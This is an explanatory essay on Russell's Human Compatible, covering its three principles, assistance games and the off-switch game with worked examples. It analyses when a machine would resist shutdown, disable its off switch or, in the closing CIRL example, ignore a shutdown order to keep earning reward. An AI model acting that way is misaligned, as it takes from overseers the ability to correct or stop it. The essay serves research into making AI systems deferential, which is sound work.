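# The three principles for beneficial machines in Stuart Russell's Human Compatible, and how they were received

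## What the book argued and where it came from

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* is a book for general readers about how people might keep control of machines more intelligent than they are. Viking published it in the United States on 8 October 2019, with the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Russell argues that research in artificial intelligence (AI) has had the wrong aim from the start. Researchers build machines that pursue whatever objective people give them, and Russell thinks nobody can write down an objective good enough to give to a very capable machine. He wants machines that serve people's preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are, and he summarizes the proposal in three principles.

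Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook first published in 1995 and now used at more than 1,300 universities. A large share of the field's students learned from it the foundations of AI that *Human Compatible* attacks. In 2016 Russell co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a research group that works on the problem *Human Compatible* describes.

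### How Russell came to the problem

The last section of the 1995 textbook is titled "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell traces the question to David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what follows if everyone agrees with them, and the panel has no answer. Russell realized that one could ask the leading figures in AI a similar question. The textbook's answer was noncommittal. By the third edition, in 2010, more people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, though most of them were outside mainstream research.

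Russell dates his change of mind about AI to 2013. In November of that year, he gave a talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London and offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including universal death, eternal life and a visit from a superior alien civilisation. He chose the arrival of superintelligent AI, partly because it could bring about some of the others. He repeated the claim in April 2014 in a *Huffington Post* article written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. From then on, he was on record as believing that AI might endanger humanity.

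One part of Russell's remedy, inverse reinforcement learning, is older than the worry it addresses. The technique infers the reward function that someone's behaviour appears to pursue. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, as a measure of how good it is. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), released the same day as the book, Russell said that his group had worked on the technique for a little over twenty years. He said they had not invented it for this purpose, but it "happens to fit".

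### The standard model

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People supply a fixed objective, and the machine optimises it. He thinks this approach came from a definition of human intelligence. Philosophers and economists had long called people intelligent to the extent that their actions could be expected to achieve their objectives, and the founders of AI applied the same definition to machines. Machines have no objectives of their own, so somebody has to supply one. In reinforcement learning, this is a reward function. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists design policies to maximise welfare or profit. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that all of these disciplines "have the same bug".

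Russell explains why the bug stayed harmless for decades. In a passage that the reviewer for AI and Faith picked out, he says the standard model is workable if either the objective is complete and correct or people can easily reset the machine. A weak program in a laboratory meets the second condition, because if it does something silly, its builders can stop it, change the objective and try again. A machine that acts across the world and can outthink its builders meets neither condition. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave much the same warning in 1960, after he saw Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to play better than Samuel did.

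Russell illustrates this failure with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then saw his food and his family turn to gold too. Midas did want gold, but his wish left out everything else he cared about, and Russell argues that any objective a person writes down is likely to do the same. His everyday example is a person asking someone for coffee, which means that on the whole they would rather have coffee than not. Suppose the person asks at a petrol station in the desert, 250 miles from the nearest town, and the station has none. A human helper would offer tea, but a machine in the standard model would treat the request as its whole purpose and set off across the desert to find coffee.

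Russell doubts that building only narrow tools would avoid these problems, for two reasons. First, work on narrow tools produces general techniques. Yann LeCun developed convolutional neural networks to read cheques at AT&T, and the same methods later transformed object recognition. Second, many useful tools have to perceive and act, as a robot vacuum cleaner does, and better versions of them tend to become more general. This is a fair argument about where research leads, but it is less persuasive as an argument that any particular narrow tool is dangerous, though Russell does not really use it that way.

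Russell gives social media as his example of the standard model already doing harm. Companies set their recommendation algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. An algorithm can raise click-through by showing people what they like, but Russell argues that it can also do so by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict. People with extreme political views click more predictably, he says, so the algorithm learns to push users towards extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO among the consequences. In his lecture slides, he concludes that the better the AI is, the worse the outcome.

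Other researchers disputed this account, which combines two claims of very different strength. The first is that if an algorithm optimises clicks over a long period, and its choices can alter a user's tastes, it may well get more clicks by altering them, even if no one intends it. This follows from the set-up, though an algorithm that only picks the item most likely to get the next click gains nothing by changing users' tastes. The second claim is that the systems in use by 2019 radicalised people on a large scale, which only measurement can settle. Even Rob Wiblin, a sympathetic reader who interviewed Russell for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, said of the damage that "we can't be sure". Russell's case does not depend on this example, which only illustrates it.

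### Staying on, and the gorillas

The standard model also makes it hard to correct a mistake after the fact. A machine might score 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. If someone switches the machine off, the probability of coffee falls to zero, while leaving it on keeps the probability higher. Any step that makes a switch-off less likely therefore raises the expected score, unless the step itself gets in the way of the coffee. Nobody has to program in a wish to survive. The same reasoning applies to nearly any other objective, which is the point of Russell's best-known line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell calls staying on an instrumental goal, which he defines as "a useful subgoal of almost any original objective" (quoted in the Cato Institute's review of *Human Compatible*). Acquiring money or computing power is another. The argument assumes that the machine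 can represent its own off-switch and plan around it, and LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador publicly rejected the inference in 2019.

This reflects a more general worry, which Russell calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on human decisions because people are more intelligent. The problem is "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" once machines are more intelligent than they are. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for his AI alignment newsletter, pointed out that people will design the machines, whereas gorillas did not design people. The comparison therefore does not show that humanity must share the gorillas' fate. On Shah's reading, it puts the burden of proof on the builders, who should have a good argument that their design avoids that fate before they go ahead.

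One way to avoid the problem is not to build such machines, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*. Russell thinks the potential benefits are too large to give up. In the calculation that Shah reports, AI that could do almost all human work might bring everyone to the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile, raising world output to nearly ten times today's level. That would add $675 trillion a year, which, if it continued forever, would have a present value of $13.5 quadrillion at a discount rate of 5 per cent.

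Russell does not think anyone can rely on having plenty of time before superintelligence arrives. In 2019 he considered it quite unlikely within the next few years, because it would need several conceptual breakthroughs, for example in understanding language and common sense. But breakthroughs are hard to predict. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine"; Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Shah disagreed with Russell about what remained to be done, and could imagine powerful systems coming from learning alone, without the breakthroughs on Russell's list. If Shah was right, the problem might arrive sooner than Russell expected, and in a different kind of machine.

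### The three principles

Russell begins with a new definition, calling machines *beneficial* to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives. Under the old definition, machines were intelligent for achieving their own. Our objectives are in us, so the machine has no direct access to them, and Russell's principles are meant to guide designers in handling that problem.

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." Preferences here are much more than tastes. The word covers everything a person cares about in how the future goes, however far off, and that includes keeping one's independence. A machine that follows this principle might therefore refuse to tie its owner's shoelaces.

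2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." In technical terms the machine starts from a prior: the probabilities it gives to possible human preferences before it has observed anything. It then revises them as evidence comes in.

3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." Behaviour is also a wide term. It takes in choices, requests, an irritated silence, and the whole record of what people have written and filmed. The request for coffee becomes one piece of evidence about what somebody wants, where the standard model would have made it the objective.

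The machine's uncertainty about human preferences separates this approach from the standard model. Russell told 80,000 Hours that he regards it as "just a statement of fact" more than a principle, because people do not fully know their own preferences. He has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he does not know whether he would like it, and nobody could have programmed the answer into a machine. He also thinks the uncertainty is useful because it gives a machine a reason to check with people before it acts, which a machine certain of its objective would lack. It also gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off, since their attempt to do so suggests that it was about to do something they would dislike. Russell and his colleagues worked this out in a formal model, and much of the later argument over the book concerns how far the result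 holds.

The word "only" in the first principle also matters, because it gives no weight to the machine's own welfare. Wiblin asked what would happen if machines turned out to have experiences. Russell said it might mean that "we really can't proceed with this enterprise at all", and he did not try to defend the principle in that case.

Russell addresses the principles to the people who design AI systems; they are not commands to type into a machine. He left open whether a finished machine would need to represent them at all. He told Wiblin that many systems trained by reinforcement learning contain no representation of their reward function, but training shapes them to score well on it. A machine could similarly embody his principles through how it is built.

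This is one difference from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which the reviewer for AI and Faith heard echoed in Russell's principles. Asimov's robots have their laws built in, in order of priority. They must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves when that conflicts with neither duty. Russell considers the law of self-protection unnecessary, because a machine that serves human preferences already has a reason to keep itself working for as long as it is useful to people and they don't prefer it switched off. Asimov's laws also assume that a robot knows what counts as harm, which Russell's machine has to find out.

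### Whom the book was for

Shah counts three audiences for the book. Russell wanted lay readers to understand what AI is and why it matters, and complained to the Future of Life Institute that people treat AI as "magic juice that triples the value of your startup company". He wanted AI researchers to give up the standard model. He also hoped to draw in academics from other fields, because the proposal depends on how behaviour reflects preferences and how to act on behalf of more than one person, questions that psychologists, economists and moral philosophers have studied for much longer than computer scientists have. The book's structure suits this mix of readers, with three chapters on intelligence in humans and machines, then three on what could go wrong, four on the proposal, and the more technical background in appendices.

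Two well-known books, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), had already argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that his book differed from them in two main ways. It explains how AI works, while the other two are easier to follow for readers who already know. It also proposes a solution to at least one of the big failure modes. He acknowledged that Bostrom had touched on a related idea called "normative uncertainty", but he did not find in either book a worked-out account of a machine that tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing what they are.

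Researchers were the hardest of these audiences to equip. In 2020, the day after he sent the fourth edition of the textbook to its publisher, Russell told 80,000 Hours that students now learn in the opening chapters that the standard model is wrong and that they should adopt the approach of *Human Compatible*. The technical chapters still use the standard model, because nearly all the field's algorithms assume a known objective. He hoped to fill the gap "in the next few years".

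## The assistance game behind the three principles

The three principles have a mathematical version that is older than the book. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Rohin Shah notes that this model, originally named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is now called an assistance game. It combines older work on inferring what people want from what they do with older work on helping people whose goals the helper cannot see.

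### From watching people to helping them

The idea of working backwards from behaviour to the objective behind it comes from control theory. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 which functions a given system's control rule was designed to optimise. Russell proposed a similar question for reinforcement learning in 1998, and this became inverse reinforcement learning.

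Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report two of Russell's reasons for wanting inverse reinforcement learning. He thought it could supply models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to write by hand. He also argued that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation. A driver's policy for dry roads may be useless on ice, but the driver still wants to arrive quickly and without a crash.

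Andrew Ng and Russell turned the idea into algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Two were for the case where the learner knows the whole policy, and a third was for the more realistic case where it has seen only some examples of behaviour. All three had the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a function that gives zero to everything makes every action equally good, so any behaviour counts as optimal. Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose the reward function that most clearly separated the observed behaviour from worse alternatives, but nothing in the behaviour shows that this function is the right one.

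In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) avoided the difficulty by setting an easier goal. Their algorithm might never recover the expert's reward function, but they showed that its behaviour would score close to the expert's under that unknown function. In a well-known application, researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Matching the expert's performance is enough for copying a pilot, but a machine that must act in situations nobody has demonstrated depends much more on having the right reward function.

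Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that inverse reinforcement learning could help give machines the right objective, but was not enough on its own. A robot that watches a person in the morning will infer that the person wants coffee, and if it simply adopted the person's reward function, it would try to get coffee for itself. Giving the robot the aim of getting people what they want easily fixes this. A harder problem is that standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts efficiently, as though there were no robot to teach, which leaves no room for teaching or asking questions. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is and say what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long, and a good pupil would ask about the button with the "puffy steam symbol".

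Earlier models of assistance had already dealt with the robot that wants coffee. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) extended a model they had first published in 2007. A person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and all rewards are measured from the person's point of view. Fern and colleagues tested their assistants with people in two game-like environments and on the task of finding folders on a computer desktop, and reported that the assistants substantially reduced users' effort.

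This is close to Russell's proposal, since the machine serves somebody else's goal without knowing what it is, but the two models treat the person differently. Fern and colleagues took the person's behavior as given and did not require it to be optimal in any sense. The assistant could learn how she behaved and adapt to it, but she had no reason to adapt to the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a second player who chooses her actions knowing the robot is there, which gives her a reason to teach it.

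### The parts of the game

A CIRL game consists of:

- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the person and to the robot;
- T, the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what this person wants;
- R, the reward function, which turns a state, a pair of actions and θ into a number;
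- P₀, the prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ, and which both players know;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. The person sees θ, but the robot does not. In each round, both see the current state and choose an action, both get the same reward, and each sees what the other did. The world then moves to a new state and the next round begins. The robot can base its choices on the states and actions it has seen so far, but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

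Russell's first principle, that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, corresponds to the shared reward, R, which is the robot's only payoff. Since R depends on what both players do, it can assign a high number to the person drinking coffee and zero to the robot drinking it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has their own desires. In the assistance game, the two players differ only in the information they have. The model assumes that the robot has no other aims and does not explain how to build such a robot.

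The second principle, the machine's initial uncertainty, corresponds to P₀ and the rule that only the person sees θ. The third principle, that the machine learns about preferences from behaviour, corresponds to no item on the list. A person's actions carry information about θ only because she acts differently for different values of θ, so how much the robot can learn depends on what it assumes about how she chooses. In the CIRL paper, as Shah explains, the robot assumes that she picks the actions that best serve her reward, taking into account that the robot does not know what that reward is. Real people often choose badly, so a robot that makes this assumption can draw the wrong conclusions.

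The game is also simpler than the book in a way that affects the argument for the second principle. The person in the game knows θ exactly, and it never changes. Russell defended the principle by arguing that people do not fully know their preferences, as with his uncertainty about durian. In the game, the robot is uncertain only about something the person already knows, so in principle she could remove the uncertainty by telling the robot. The game is therefore a good model of the problem of communicating preferences, but it leaves out the problem of people discovering what they want.

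### Solving it as a problem for one player

Games in which two cooperating players know different things are extremely hard to solve in general, because each player has to keep track of what the other might have seen. The known methods for finding the best pair of policies take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the assistance game is easier, because the players see the same things except for θ, which the person learns at the beginning.

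"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses a construction by Nayyar and others from 2013, which replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees only what both players see, so it does not know θ. In each round it gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule for choosing her action based on θ, which only she knows. The coordinator then sees what she did and revises its probabilities for θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard kind of problem in which one decision-maker acts without seeing the whole state of the world. The number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ, and it does not grow as the game goes on.

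The robot therefore does not need to remember the history, because there is always a best pair of policies in which both players act only on the current state and the robot's belief, meaning the probabilities it now gives to each θ. The robot can also start helping before it has finished learning. It can try something and watch how the person reacts, but it has to weigh what it would learn against how bad a mistake would be. The off-switch game, in which the robot can pause and let a person decide whether to stop it, is a small game of this kind.

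### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that a person who acts as though the robot were not there may teach it badly. They used a two-phase version of the game. In the first phase, the person acts and the robot learns. In the second, the robot acts alone and gets no more evidence, so its best strategy is to maximise the average of the reward functions that are still possible, weighted by their probabilities.

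Their example is about making office supplies. *Human Compatible* calls the person in such stories Harriet and the robot Robbie, whom Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) describes as "a sort of Jetsons-esque butler". Harriet values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Robbie starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. Harriet first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and Robbie then chooses whether to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

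If Harriet ignores Robbie, she makes two paperclips when θ is above 0.5 and two staples when it is below. She might make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, where she is indifferent between her options. If Robbie expects this behavior and sees her make two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees her make one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because at that value 50 of each are worth 50, while 90 of either item are worth only 45.

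Harriet can work all of this out in advance. Her total, counting what both of them make, is then:

| Harriet makes | Robbie makes | Total value to Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if only her own turn counted, she should make two staples. But Robbie would then make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, Robbie will make 50 of each, which are worth 50. She gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later.

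She should switch to two paperclips only when 92θ exceeds 51, which means θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. By the same reasoning, she should switch to two staples when θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Between these values she should make one of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the same thresholds. Robbie has no reason to change its response when it takes her new strategy into account. Two paperclips now mean that θ is between 0.554 and 1, with an average of about 0.777, so making 90 paperclips is still its best choice.

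The proof needs only one game in which Harriet teaches Robbie badly when she acts as if she were alone, and this is such a game, though the advantage of teaching is small. If every θ is equally likely, Harriet's average total is 69 when she ignores Robbie and about 69.27 when she teaches, because teaching changes her choice only when she cares almost equally about the two items. Her average would be about 69.28 if Robbie knew θ from the start, so she gets nearly all of the possible benefit from one choice among three options.

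### The experiment

To see how much teaching helps in a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot moving around a grid where some areas are worth more than others. The reward at each point is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, and θ is the list of weights. Each feature depends on the distance from a centre whose position both players know. For the first half of the run, a demonstrator steers and the robot watches. The robot infers the weights with a version of inverse reinforcement learning that treats the demonstrator as an expert who makes occasional mistakes. It then steers by those weights for the second half.

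The researchers compared two kinds of demonstrator on 500 randomly chosen sets of weights. An expert demonstrator collected as much reward as it could during its half. In the illustrated example, it goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. A teaching demonstrator gave up some reward to follow a path whose features were closer to what the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true weights. In the same example, it visits both valuable areas, and the robot forms a much better picture of the map.

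Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the result by regret, the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the true weights. With 3 features, average regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after teaching. With 10 features, it was 16.1 and 4.3. They say that the gap is especially large with 10 features, but their figures hardly support this. The gap grows only from 11.1 to 11.8, and teaching removes a smaller share of the regret with 10 features (about 73 per cent) than with 3 (about 98 per cent). With 10 features, the robot acted fairly well after teaching even though its estimate of the weights was still poor, with the average squared error falling only from 15.3 to 13.3.

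Both demonstrators were computer programs, and the teaching program relied on knowing how the robot learned, so the result is good evidence that teaching helps when the teacher has that knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected experienced users of such systems to start demonstrating this way. That seems plausible, but a simulation without people cannot confirm it.

### What the simple version leaves out

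In a popular account of the game, the Future of Life Institute described a robot whose only purpose is to make a person happy. The robot does not know what she wants and learns by watching her. This describes the robot's side reasonably well, but most of the demanding assumptions concern the person and what the two players know about each other.

Both players have to know the game they are in. Harriet makes one of each because she knows that Robbie can make 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If Robbie could make 100 of one kind, making two paperclips would lead to a total of 102θ, which exceeds 51 as soon as θ is above 0.5, and she would have no reason to compromise. If she wrongly believed that Robbie could make 100, she would stop compromising even though compromising would have helped her. The two also share the prior. Harriet has to know roughly what Robbie already believes to judge what it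 will infer from her action, and the true θ has to be among the values that Robbie considers possible, because otherwise no demonstration can lead Robbie to it.

Harriet also has to follow her part of the best pair of policies, and Robbie has to expect her to. Suppose she wants only paperclips and makes two, but Robbie has settled on the opposite code, in which two paperclips are a request for staples. Robbie then makes 90 staples, leaving her with 2 paperclips instead of 92. The opposite code can also sustain itself. If Harriet knew that Robbie was using it, her best reply would be to make staples when she wanted paperclips, and Robbie's reading of her would then be correct. They would both do slightly worse than under the obvious code, but neither could do better by changing alone.

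People are unlikely to choose the opposite code for paperclips. But Russell counts almost anything people do as behaviour, including an irritated silence, and it is much less obvious which code a person is using then. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the best pair of policies represents what the two players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ, and that a real robot would have to cope with not knowing her strategy. Their method in effect programs both players, which they said may not be feasible when one of them is human. They suggested that the calculated policies might still help to train people as teachers, and they left to future work how two independent players reach a good pair of policies.

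The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. In every round, the imaginary coordinator has to choose a rule that gives Harriet an action for each possible value of θ. If she has three possible actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 59,049 such rules, not counting Robbie's choices. Fern and colleagues had already proved that even their simpler problem, in which the person never adapts, is as hard as POMDPs in general over a limited number of steps, even when every action has a predictable effect on the world. They made progress by restricting the problem further, to cases where the assistant's actions never do harm and the person always accepts useful help. In those cases, a simple short-sighted rule performs almost as well as an assistant that knows the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solved the paperclip game exhaustively but needed an approximation for the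 robot on the grid.

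## Why an uncertain machine lets itself be switched off

Russell's claim that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off comes from a very small assistance game. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave a robot one possible action and an off switch, which a person can press and the robot can disable, to find out when the robot would leave the switch alone. In 2015 Nate Soares and others had tried to adjust a machine's objective so that it would accept a shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. They instead made the machine uncertain about the objective.

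### The game and the proof

Suppose Robbie is considering an action that is worth u to Harriet. Harriet knows u, but Robbie knows only the possible values and how likely each one is. Robbie wants the highest payoff for Harriet and moves first. It can:

- act at once, without giving Harriet a chance to stop it, for a payoff of u;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- tell Harriet what it proposes and wait, in which case she either lets it act, for u, or switches it off, for 0.

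If Harriet always chooses what is best for her, waiting yields u when u is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(u, 0). Robbie has to choose before it knows u, so it compares averages weighted by its own probabilities, written E[...]. The value of waiting is E[max(u, 0)]. Without Harriet, the best Robbie can do is the larger of E[u] and 0. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, its average is never less than E[u] or 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever Robbie thinks u could be positive or negative, even if it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good.

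This is a case of a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Harriet's answer tells Robbie whether u is positive, which is all it needs to choose between acting and stopping. The answer is informative only because it depends on u. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of u, waiting would be worth half of E[u], and one of the other two options would always be at least as good.

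Uncertainty about the objective makes no difference in most AI problems. If a machine can learn nothing more about its reward function, it will behave the same whether it considers every possible reward function or only their average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a machine with an off switch can learn more, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence about the reward.

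### Booking a hotel

In an example from *Human Compatible*, Robbie is deciding whether to book Harriet into an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so Robbie would book if the only alternative were to do nothing. If it waits for Harriet to decide, there is a 60 per cent chance that she wants the room, in which case its average value to her is 30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18. The extra 8 comes from Harriet preventing a bad booking, which has a 40 per cent chance of happening and an average loss of 20.

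Now suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the booking is good or bad. She approves good bookings with probability 1 − e, which adds 18(1 − e) to the value of waiting, and bad ones with probability e, which subtracts 8e. Waiting is then worth 18 − 26e. When e exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31, this is less than 10, the value of booking without asking, so Robbie does better not to ask.

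Robbie tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes surer that the booking is good. The average value of booking is the same in every row here, but the range of possible values narrows:

| Robbie's range for u | Value of booking at once | Value of waiting if Harriet never errs | Error rate above which Robbie books at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
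| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, Robbie is sure that Harriet wants the room. Asking her gains nothing, and any chance of a wrong answer makes asking worse than booking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise proved that if a machine is certain of the exact value of u, waiting is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. A machine in the standard model has this certainty because it takes its objective as given. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most machines in practice treat their goals as settled, in which case the argument from uncertainty would not apply to them. It acknowledges a rival view that training which rewards deference could make a machine defer even without uncertainty.

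### People who make mistakes

A fixed error rate is probably unrealistic, since people tend to take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model in which serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Harriet lets Robbie act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where u is the action's value to her and β measures how erratic she is. At β = 0 she never errs, and when β is very large she approves any action with probability close to one half. If β is 10, she approves an action worth 40 about 98 per cent of the time, but an action worth 1 only 52 per cent of the time.

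The value of waiting depends on which decisions Harriet gets wrong, as well as how many. With β at 10 in the hotel example, she gives the wrong answer about 14 per cent of the time, but waiting is still worth about 16.5 because most of her mistakes concern rooms she hardly cares about. If she made mistakes at the same overall rate regardless of the stakes, waiting would be worth about 14.4.

When Robbie's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative has an exact formula:

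Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(override)

The slope is how much more likely Harriet is to approve when u rises slightly, so it measures how well her answers follow her interests. P(override) is the probability that she reverses what Robbie would have done on its own. If her answers did not depend on u, the slope would be zero, and Robbie would lose the second term by asking. If μ is zero, Robbie has no leaning either way, and even a very erratic Harriet is worth consulting as long as her answers are slightly better than chance.

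Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not defer to the toddler it is taking to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a terrible judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. That seems right, but a car that mistook a competent adult for a poor judge would ignore the adult for the same reason. Robbie's deference therefore depends on how competent it thinks Harriet is, as well as on how unsure it is about her preferences.

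Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a machine will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. In their calculations, Robbie gets a noisy report of each customer's tastes, which vary. Robbie was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. A designer might try to get more deference by making it very uncertain, for instance by programming it to treat information about its customers as less reliable than it is. The extra uncertainty gave Robbie a stronger reason to wait but, beyond a point, made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Harriet can veto a bad proposal, but a robot that knows nothing about her tastes is unlikely to propose the hotel she wants.

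### Which mistakes matter

Bell-curve beliefs and a single formula for human error are convenient assumptions, but there is no reason to expect either in practice. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allowed any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. They showed that Robbie's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that u is positive, the average of u when it is positive and when it is negative, and the probability that Harriet answers correctly in each case. A misprint in their main theorem makes the formula for waiting count the losses Harriet prevents instead of those she lets through, but their proof has the correct version.

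With the correct formula, acting at once is better than waiting when the gains Harriet would wrongly block are larger than the losses she would rightly block. Her two kinds of mistake therefore affect Robbie's choice differently. If she never refuses a good booking but lets through a share y of the bad ones, waiting is worth 18 − 8y. This is never less than 10, the value of booking at once, so Robbie has no reason to bypass her. If she blocks every bad booking but also refuses a share x of the good ones, waiting is worth 18(1 − x), and Robbie does better by booking at once when x exceeds about 0.44. A machine that expects its action to do good has reason to disable the switch only if it expects people to press it when they shouldn't.

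Wängberg and colleagues treated a person who errs 10 per cent of the time as someone who has a 10 per cent chance of wanting the opposite of what is good for her. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) found this counterintuitive. They also wanted the robot's uncertainty to come from learning about the person, as it does in Russell's principles. In their version, a person first compares pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from these comparisons and then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the old one or let her choose.

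Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of tastes, with 30 noisy comparisons for each, and compared four ways of estimating them. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots using the three methods that tracked uncertainty all deferred some of the time, with little difference between them. Benavoli and colleagues concluded that designers should avoid models with no measure of uncertainty, because robots that use them risk disabling their own off switches. That conclusion counts any decision made without asking as disabling the switch, but a robot that acts without permission has not necessarily stopped anyone from unplugging it.

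Benavoli and colleagues also considered what happens if asking lowers the payoff. A robot with no uncertainty then never asks, even if the person is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot asks only when the answer is worth more than the loss, so in the hotel example, Robbie would stop consulting an infallible Harriet if each question lowered her payoff by more than 8.

### A longer game

Robbie loses nothing when Harriet switches it off in the off-switch game, because the game ends there anyway. Rohin Shah pointed out that a real assistant would usually have more to do. If Robbie is fairly confident that some action is safe, such as doing nothing, its best plan may be to disable the switch, do nothing, and watch Harriet until it understands why she wanted to switch it off. It can then be useful to her, whereas a switched-off robot provides zero value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged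 a similar possibility. Harriet's use of the switch is the only source of information about u in their game, and they said that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from them, and then decide.

Shah thought this plan was not great but not obviously bad, since the robot does nothing until it knows how to help. He expected really bad outcomes only if an error in the robot's assumptions made it confident in the wrong reward.

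Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave worked through a longer game in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, where corrigibility means roughly what deference means here. Their game has 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 to the person each time and the other worth 1. In the first round, the robot proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action was bad, but 99 rounds are left and it has not yet asked about the other action. Its best move is to ignore the instruction, skip the rest of the round and propose the other action in the next one. It could earn 99 this way, but would earn nothing by shutting down.

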